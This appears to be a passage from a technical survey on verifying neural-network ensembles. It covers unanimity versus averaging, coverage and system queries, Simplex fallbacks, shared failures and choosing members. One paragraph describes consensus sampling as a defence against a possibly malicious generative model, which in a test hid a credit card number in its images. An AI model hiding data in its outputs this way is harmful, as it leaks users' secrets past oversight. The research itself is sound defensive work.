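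Many of the refusals were also unnecessary, because the average of the ten members was right on roughly six out of seven rejected images. When all ten members agree, their average gives the same answer, so the two methods share the 0.1 per cent of errors made unanimously. The average's other errors, about 1.4 per cent of the images, must fall among the 9.7 per cent that the unanimity rule rejected. The only unanimous error in the 1,000 images was on one labelled 6, which all ten networks classified as a 1.

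Jonas and Evans also trained a pair of members, one to resist changes that would make an image look like an odd digit and the other to resist changes towards even digits. They could certify only 35.6 per cent of images for this pair. But their test requires one member, or the average, to resist every wrong answer. To rule out a unanimous wrong answer, it is enough that for each wrong digit, at least one member never predicts it. The first network resisted changes towards odd digits on 86.5 per cent of images. If the second did equally well against even digits, the pair would rule out a unanimous wrong answer on at least 73 per cent.

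### Why a certified average also certifies unanimity

Jonas and Evans proved that if the average of the members' scores is certified to give the right class t throughout a neighbourhood, then a unanimous vote can't be wrong there. Suppose every member predicted the same wrong class u at some input in the neighbourhood. The outputs for which u wins form a convex set, so the average would also predict u, which contradicts the certificate.

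The theorem doesn't require any individual member to be robust. Different members may prevent the unanimous error at different inputs. Verifying the average can therefore be a better test of unanimity than checking each member separately, and so the table's figures for unanimity are too low. For the ten-member ensemble, for example, the table gives 85.4 per cent, but at least 85.6 per cent of images must be certifiable under unanimity.

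An ensemble that avoids wrong answers under unanimity can still give them under averaging. If one of two members puts the right class ahead by 1 and the other puts a wrong class ahead by 3, unanimity gives no answer and averaging gives a wrong one. Averaging therefore needs a stronger guarantee than unanimity, but it always gives an answer.

### Unanimous errors

Unanimity fails when all the members make the same mistake. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes a system that translates questions into database queries using simple word-to-symbol mappings. It considers every mapping that fits the training examples and answers only if they all agree. The system avoids shared mistakes by making the strong assumption that the true mapping is among them, which guarantees that every answer is correct. On a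 standard set of geography questions, it made no errors and produced 59 per cent of the full queries. A developer who combines several imperfect neural networks can't assume that one of them is right on every input. Coverage, the weaker assumption that at least one network is right on each input, still needs proof.

Without such a proof, the risk depends heavily on the task. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gave the same questions to four language models from different developers and measured how often all four agreed on a wrong answer. They did so on 0.4 per cent of questions in a mathematics test, 3.0 per cent in a graduate-level science test and 14.3 per cent in a broad knowledge test. Liu attributes the last figure to the test's multiple-choice format, which makes wrong answers more likely to coincide.

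Different models almost never generate exactly the same image or long text, so *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares the probabilities that models assign to an output instead of requiring identical answers. Its algorithm draws an output from one of k models at random and computes the probability that each model would have produced it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. An output that only one model was likely to produce therefore has little chance of acceptance. After R rejections, the algorithm refuses to answer.

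Kalai and colleagues prove that their algorithm's risk of producing an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If two of three models each have a risk of 1 in 10,000, the third may be malicious, and R = 4, the algorithm's risk is at most 4 in 10,000. The proof doesn't require a definition of "unsafe" or knowledge of which models are safe. But the algorithm refuses too often unless the safe models tend to produce similar outputs, and even harmless language models may have very little overlap in their outputs.

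In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its images. The algorithm never returned an image containing the hidden number, and its refusal rate fell from 37 per cent at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. Kalai and colleagues present this as a sanity check, because the hidden messages were unusually easy to detect from the probabilities.

### What refusal can achieve

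If refusing always counts as compliant, a system that never answers satisfies every specification, so a useful requirement must also limit how often the system refuses. Tramèr (2021) does this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* by requiring the right answer on the original image while allowing the system to refuse altered versions.

Under this definition, Tramèr proves that a classifier that may refuse and is robust at radius ε can be turned into one that never refuses and is robust at ε/2. When the original classifier refuses an image, the new one searches within ε/2 for an image that the original accepts and returns the original's answer for it. If an attacker has moved the image by at most ε/2, the search must succeed, because the unaltered image is within range. Any other image it finds is within ε of the unaltered one, so the answer is still right.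 The search is usually too slow for practical use, but the proof shows that allowing a classifier to refuse can at most double the achievable radius.

The reverse construction needs only one network. Suppose the network has a certificate at radius 0.05 for an unaltered image, and the system refuses any input without such a certificate. An attacker who moves the image by up to 0.1 can then cause a refusal but not a wrong answer. If the altered image had a certificate for another class, the two certified neighbourhoods would overlap, and the network would have to predict two classes for the same point, which is impossible. This single-network system would have been a fairer comparison for the unanimous ensembles of Jonas and Evans, although it has to run a verifier on every input.

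A network can also learn when to refuse to answer. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) adds several "abstain" classes. The network then passes verification against a wrong class if the right class or an abstain class provably scores higher than the wrong one.

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proposes an ensemble that refuses to answer when the vote is too close to pass a statistical test. This limits the chance that the ensemble's answer differs from the one most networks trained by the same process would give. The answer may still violate the specification, because all of those networks may violate it.

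### What the fallback must do

Refusing to answer is safe if someone can deal with the input later, as when a mail-sorting machine sets aside a letter whose address it can't read. A collision-avoidance system can't wait, so it needs a fallback that takes over whenever the ensemble's members disagree.

If the members have coverage and the fallback complies on every input they refuse, the whole system complies on all of X. The developer will rarely have an exact description of the refused inputs, so the simplest approach is to prove that the fallback complies everywhere in X. But such a fallback would satisfy the specification on its own, so the ensemble would serve only to improve performance.

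Control engineers have long used this division of labour in the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simple, verified one and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the simple controller doesn't have to do everything the high-performance one does. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it often just stops the system or carries out simple safe operations. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also requires the simple controller to keep the system stable, and lets the monitor return control to the high-performance controller only once the system is safe and stable again.

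The fallback must also take over early enough. A vehicle that can stop safely now may be unable to do so a second later, and the ensemble's members may not disagree until after that point. Some Simplex monitors therefore predict which states the system could reach and switch while the fallback can still keep it safe. A unanimity check uses only the current input and makes no such prediction, so the developer has to write a specification that allows only answers that leave the system in a state the fallback can handle.

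Another neural network trained on the same data would be a poor fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a learned component can share the same faults, and recommends a simple, verifiable backup that works differently. For ACAS Xu, Pagetti (2023) outlines a hybrid design with a safety net for situations where the networks don't reproduce the original lookup table well.

The fallback also needs enough capacity to handle the refusals. Jonas and Evans's ten-member ensemble rejected nearly a tenth of ordinary images. An attacker could probably force many more refusals, because changing one member's answer is enough to cause one, and nine of the ten members were not trained to protect the digit in question.

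## Verifying the ensemble as a whole and choosing its members

Unanimity and runtime checks rely on coverage, meaning that at least one member satisfies the specification on each input. With an average or a median, the developer must instead prove that the ensemble's own output satisfies it. A verifier can prove either property if the developer combines the members into a single network. The main obstacles are that this network is large and that similarly trained members tend to fail on the same inputs.

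### The coverage query and the system query

In the coverage query, the verifier looks for a common violation, which is

an x in X for which N₁(x), ..., N_k(x) all lie outside Y.

If the verifier proves that no such x exists, the members cover each other's errors. To run this query on an ordinary verifier, the developer places the members side by side in one network, gives them all the same input and joins their outputs into one list. Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, did this to compare image classifiers in pairs.

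The specification determines how complicated the query is. A network violates property 2 of ACAS Xu when its score for "clear of conflict" is higher than each of the other four scores, so three versions violate it on the same input when 12 inequalities all hold. A digit classifier violates labelled robustness when any of the nine wrong digits gets the highest score. With two classifiers there are 81 combinations of wrong digits to rule out, and with five there are 59,049. If the ensemble requires unanimity, the developer can use a simpler query that covers only nine cases for any number of members, because the ensemble outputs a wrong digit only when every member chooses that digit.

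In the system query, the verifier searches for an x in X where the ensemble's output F(x) lies outside Y. The combined network must include the rule that combines the members' outputs. An average needs only one more layer of weighted sums. A ReLU network can also compute a median by repeatedly taking the larger and smaller of two outputs a and b, which are b + ReLU(a − b) and a − ReLU(a − b).

Routing is harder to include because its output can change discontinuously, unlike a ReLU network's. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark based on database software in which one network's prediction decides which network runs next. The benchmark's designers replaced these with a single larger network because verifiers handled switching between networks badly or not at all. Verifying each region separately avoids this problem.

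A majority vote also jumps, but the developer can verify it with coverage queries on small groups. Three members can produce a forbidden majority only if two of them fail on the same input, so the developer only needs to check the three pairs. For five members, the developer would check the ten groups of three.

The running example shows how the two queries differ. The outputs of the networks A(x) = 2 ReLU(−x) and B(x) = 2 ReLU(x) must not exceed 0.8 on [−1, 1]. A verifier that tracks only ranges finds that each output lies between 0 and 2, so it can't rule out an input where both exceed 0.8. It then splits on A's neuron. If the neuron is inactive, A outputs zero. If it is active, x is negative, so B outputs zero. At least one network therefore meets the limit on every input, which proves coverage.

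The answer to the system query depends on the rule for combining the two outputs. The verifier finds a proof when the rule takes the smaller output, but x = 1 is a counterexample when it takes the larger output or the average.

### How the cost grows

An ensemble of k members with n neurons each gives the verifier k × n neurons to branch on and up to 2^(kn) combinations of active and inactive states. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so an ensemble of three versions has 900.

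The worst case is pessimistic, partly because the members share an input. The neurons of A and B can't both be active, so one of their four combinations of states is impossible. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes a way to find such links. The verifier fixes one neuron as active or inactive, records which other neurons this forces into a single state, and uses the results to skip impossible cases. With this addition, Marabou and α,β-CROWN proved up to 34 per cent more problems. The verifier treats an ensemble placed side by side as one network, so the method should also find links between members.

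In practice, the extra neurons can still make verification much slower. Amir and colleagues used classifiers with only 30 hidden neurons each. In 2022, Marabou typically took a few seconds to check a pair of them, and about 1 per cent of these queries timed out. When the team tried to verify the average of five classifiers, 35 per cent of the queries were still unfinished after 24 hours.

Verifiers have improved considerably since then. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its robustness requirements, which covered changes to anywhere from a single pixel to every pixel.

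But the number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 requirements. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark would probably not reveal false proofs.) Unstable neurons, which can be active or inactive within the region, matter more, and every new member of an ensemble adds its own. ReluSplitter, a tool for generating benchmarks, makes networks harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the network's function.

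For the aircraft networks, a coverage query on two or three versions is probably feasible. One 2026 benchmark has 50 problems about "isomorphic" ACAS Xu networks, written in the new format that allows several networks per specification. The organisers have not yet published a description, but the name suggests comparisons between networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN solved all 50, with about 100 seconds for each, and three other tools solved between 32 and 40.

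ACAS Xu networks also have only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region instead of splitting on neurons. It can stop dividing a piece as soon as it proves that one member satisfies the specification there. Each additional member adds one network to check on each piece, but the input still has five dimensions. A router can then use the finished pieces to select the proven member for each input.

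### Bounding several networks together

A verifier that analyses each member separately can miss that the members together cover every input. At every input, at least one of A and B complies. This is a weaker condition than a single member complying at every input, which neither A nor B does.

Banerjee, Xu and Singh, in *Scalable Relational Verification and Training for Deep Neural Networks*, solve a closely related problem with a tool called RACoon. They want to prove that no single change, applied to two images, makes a network misclassify both. Each image may have its own harmful change, so separate checks can't settle the question. RACoon computes a linear lower bound on each margin, a₁ + L₁ · Δ and a₂ + L₂ · Δ, where Δ is the change to the image. It then looks for weights λ₁ and λ₂ that are not negative, add up to 1 and satisfy

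λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ − ε ‖λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂‖₁ ≥ 0.

The left side is a lower bound on the weighted average of the two margins. If this average is never negative, the margins can't both be negative, so the network classifies at least one of the images correctly. The same argument works for two networks that receive the same image.

If the limit in the running example were 1.1 instead of 0.8, the verifier could prove coverage without splitting. Standard linear bounds give A(x) ≤ 1 − x and B(x) ≤ 1 + x on [−1, 1]. The average of these bounds is 1, so A and B can't both exceed 1.1 for the same x. With the actual limit of 0.8, the verifier has to split because the bounds allow both outputs to reach 1 at x = 0.

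RACoon's formula has the same form as the guaranteed lead that RobBoost maximises for an averaging ensemble. But an averaging ensemble must use the same weights for every input, whereas a verifier checking coverage can choose new weights for each region. It can put all the weight on B for the negative half of the interval and all the weight on A for the positive half, so A and B can have coverage even though no fixed average of them complies.

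In *Multi-Network Relational Verification and Certifiable Training*, Banerjee, Gomber and Xu extend joint bounds to ensembles of different networks, including specifications that allow one member to fail. In all six settings with three-member ensembles, the ensemble's accuracy, which appears to be certified accuracy, was below that of its best member. With three networks trained for certification and ε = 2/255, for example, the ensemble reached 56 per cent and its best member 58. Some of the shortfall may come from loose bounds, which tend to get looser as the combined network grows.

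### Why members fail on the same inputs

Different versions of a network usually have much in common. Versions trained on the same data learn the same labelling mistakes. Their training data is also sparse in the same parts of the input space, so their outputs there depend on how they extrapolate from other parts, and networks with the same design may extrapolate similarly. Versions made from one parent also share most of its features, and small changes to its weights tend to leave its worst violations in place.

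The ACAS Xu networks suggest that a common cause can lead many networks to violate the same property. Each network learned from a different part of the original lookup table, yet 35 of the 36 that Katz and colleagues checked violated property 2. This result doesn't show that the networks fail on the same inputs, but versions of one network, trained on the same part of the table, would have even more in common.

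Software engineers encountered the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system takes a vote, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea with 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently from one specification. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six made no errors in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as one would expect if their failures were independent.

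Multiplying failure rates is therefore risky. If three networks each fail on 1 per cent of inputs, the product of their rates is one in a million, but this is the rate at which all three fail together only if the failures are independent. In the running example, A fails on 30 per cent of the interval and N on 60 per cent, which gives a product of 18 per cent, but they fail together on 30 per cent because N fails wherever A does. The product can also be too high, as it is for A and B, where it is 9 per cent although they never fail together.

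Even a correct product of the members' failure rates would not be a formal guarantee, because a failure rate applies to inputs drawn from a particular distribution, whereas a specification applies to every input in X. If the members fail together on one input in a million, an attacker could still find those inputs, and a change in operating conditions could make them frequent.

### Choosing members by their shared errors

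Amir and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to select ensemble members that rarely fail together. They trained ten MNIST classifiers that differed only through randomness in training, and divided them into two ensembles of five. They chose 200 images that all ten networks classified correctly. For each pair of networks in an ensemble, they used Marabou to search for a slightly altered version of each image that both networks would misclassify, though not necessarily as the same digit.

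All 200 images showed a 0, the digit the networks classified most accurately. Amir and colleagues reasoned that errors near such easy images should be rare, so shared errors there would reveal a hidden tendency for the networks to fail together.

A pair's mutual error score is the share of the 200 images for which Marabou found a shared error. A member's uniqueness score is 1 minus its average mutual error score with the other four members. For example, at a radius of 0.02, network 2 shared an error with a partner in 93 of 800 checks, so its uniqueness score was 88.4 per cent.

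The table gives the average mutual error score over the ten pairs in each ensemble, calculated from the published counts. The last column is for one of two ensembles trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested around 200 images of coats.

| Radius | First MNIST ensemble | Second MNIST ensemble | Fashion-MNIST ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.02 | 9.9% | 2.4% | 28.8% |
| 0.03 | 32.6% | 9.1% | 58.0% |
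| 0.04 | 60.0% | 23.3% | 78.9% |
| 0.05 | 77.9% | 41.4% | 93.0% |

Networks that differ only through randomness in training often share violations, even around easy images. These figures are lower limits because Amir and colleagues, to save time, considered only one wrong class for each image, the one that ranked second for the unchanged image. A pair that shares no error involving that class could still share one involving another.

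An ensemble has coverage around an image if at least one pair of its members has no common violation there. At a radius of 0.02, network 9 in the second MNIST ensemble shared an error with a partner in only 9 of 800 checks, which covered 200 images for each of its four partners. With at least one partner, it therefore shared errors around no more than two images. If the search had included every wrong class and given the same results, it would have proved coverage around at least 198 of the 200 images. A larger group can have coverage even where every pair has a common violation, because the pairs may fail on different inputs, but checking this requires larger queries.

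To improve an ensemble, Amir and colleagues replace a member that has a low uniqueness score with an unused network that scores higher alongside the remaining four. Each swap lowers the number of shared errors around the chosen images, so the process must eventually stop.

In one experiment, network 9 replaced network 2 in the first MNIST ensemble. At a radius of 0.04, network 2 had a uniqueness score of 36.6 per cent, while network 9 scored 72.0 per cent in its place. Network 2 had the highest ordinary accuracy in its ensemble, so that measure would not have identified it as the weak member.

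They then verified the averaged outputs of the old and new ensembles on inputs close to 200 random test images of all digits. They describe the new ensemble's robust accuracy as "significantly higher" but show the gains only in charts. In almost every case where the old ensemble was robust, the new one was too. Replacing network 5 with network 9 also helped, and deliberately bad swaps in the second ensemble reduced its robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, two successive swaps each improved the ensemble, except at one radius, where timeouts affected the result. Ordinary accuracy never changed by more than 0.2 percentage points.

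These gains may have little to do with how well the members complement each other. A network can have a low uniqueness score because it fails where the others do, or because it fails often. At every radius, each of the five networks from the second ensemble scored higher in network 2's place than network 2 had. Amir and colleagues also note that any network from the first ensemble could have weakened the second. This suggests that the second ensemble's networks were individually more robust, in which case testing each network by itself might have been enough.

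The experiment shows that a verifier finds many shared errors that attacks miss. Across 108,000 checks on both datasets, Marabou found 49,978 shared errors, while the best of three attacks found 27,703. On MNIST, that attack found only a third as many as Marabou. A developer who relied on attacks would greatly underestimate how often the members fail together. The attacks took only seconds, though, so they are a sensible first step.

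### Reusing proofs between similar queries

Choosing members this way involves thousands of similar queries, and much of the work is repeated. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses the proof for an original network to verify a version that has been pruned or quantised (stored with less precise weights). The original proof contains combinations of neuron states that rule out a violation, and MUC-G4 reduces each one to a minimal combination that still does. In the coverage proof for A and B, "A's neuron is inactive" is a minimal combination, because A then outputs zero. MUC-G4 then checks which minimal combinations still rule out a violation in the compressed network, and searches further only where one no longer does.

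Quantising the ACAS Xu networks left at least 90 per cent of the combinations valid in every proof, and all of them valid in 17 per cent of the proofs. Pruning invalidated more combinations. After Li and Li removed a fifth of the connections from small MNIST classifiers, at least 80 per cent of the combinations remained valid in only 47 per cent of the proofs, and no more than 20 per cent remained valid in about one proof in six.

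Reuse made verification about 14 times faster on average for ACAS Xu and 9 times faster for MNIST. These averages leave out problems that neither method could finish. Three of the pruned MNIST cases became much slower. Li and Li compared MUC-G4 with a simple solver of their own, so the results don't show how much reuse would help a tool such as α,β-CROWN.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, take combinations of neuron states found impossible in one query and reuse them in later queries on the same network. They prove that these combinations remain impossible if the new query narrows the input set, the set of forbidden outputs, or both. Marabou ran up to 1.9 times faster as a result. The theorem doesn't apply once the weights change, so it doesn't justify reusing the combinations between rounds of retraining a single network.

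However, it can carry results from a coverage query on k members to one on k + 1 if the existing members stay the same. The developer can treat the first query as one about all k + 1 networks in which the new member may output anything. Requiring the new member to fail as well shrinks the set of outputs that count as a common violation, so the theorem applies. This doesn't work for the system query of an averaging ensemble, because adding a member changes the average.

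### A loop that adds members

A developer can also use the coverage query to build an ensemble step by step:

1. Start with the original network.
2. Run the coverage query on all the members. If the verifier proves that they have no common violation, stop.
3. If it finds one, train a new member that complies there and remains as accurate as possible elsewhere.
4. Add the new member and return to step 2.

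In the running example, the verifier might first find that N fails at 0.9. Training might then produce A, which complies on the whole positive half of the interval. N and A both fail at −0.9, and training on that input might produce B. Since N, A and B have no common violation, the loop stops.

This loop has an advantage over retraining a single network because the existing members don't change. An input that one of them handles correctly can never become a common violation later, and each new member has to comply only at the latest common violation, not at every earlier one as well.

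The loop may still run forever. N complies up to 0.4 on the positive half of the interval. Suppose the verifier returns the counterexample 0.5 and the new member complies up to 0.7, halfway between 0.4 and 1. The verifier then returns 0.8, and the next member complies up to 0.85, again halfway to 1. If this pattern continues, each new member complies closer to 1 than the last, but they all fail at x = 1.

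The loop is certain to stop if X is bounded and every new member complies at all inputs within some fixed distance r of the common violation it was trained on. Each new common violation must then be more than r away from all the earlier ones, and there is room for only finitely many such points. If X is [−1, 1] in each of d dimensions and distance means the largest change to any coordinate, the loop adds at most

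(2/r)^d

members, with 2/r rounded up to a whole number. With r = 0.1, that is 20 members for one input but 3.2 million for five. The proof therefore offers little practical reassurance, although a good new member would probably comply over a much larger area.

In the running example, a network that outputs zero everywhere would end the loop immediately if step 3 had no accuracy requirement. But if the developer sets a strict requirement, there may be no network of the chosen size that both meets it and complies at the new input.

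It is unclear whether anyone has tested exactly this loop. Wong and colleagues built their cascades in a similar way, and the later members were weak. The same could happen here if training concentrates too heavily on common violations. In work on multi-network verification, Banerjee and colleagues propose a related method that trains the members together so that their adversarial examples don't overlap.

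The algorithm in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* has the same structure, but Blum and colleagues find the difficult inputs for each new member by sampling, and stop early if they become too rare to find. This can achieve a low error rate but not coverage, because each round is only guaranteed to handle a fixed share of the remaining difficult inputs. The coverage query can find the remaining violations. A developer could therefore start with sampling or attacks, while violations are still easy to find, and use the slower verifier only when these methods find nothing more.
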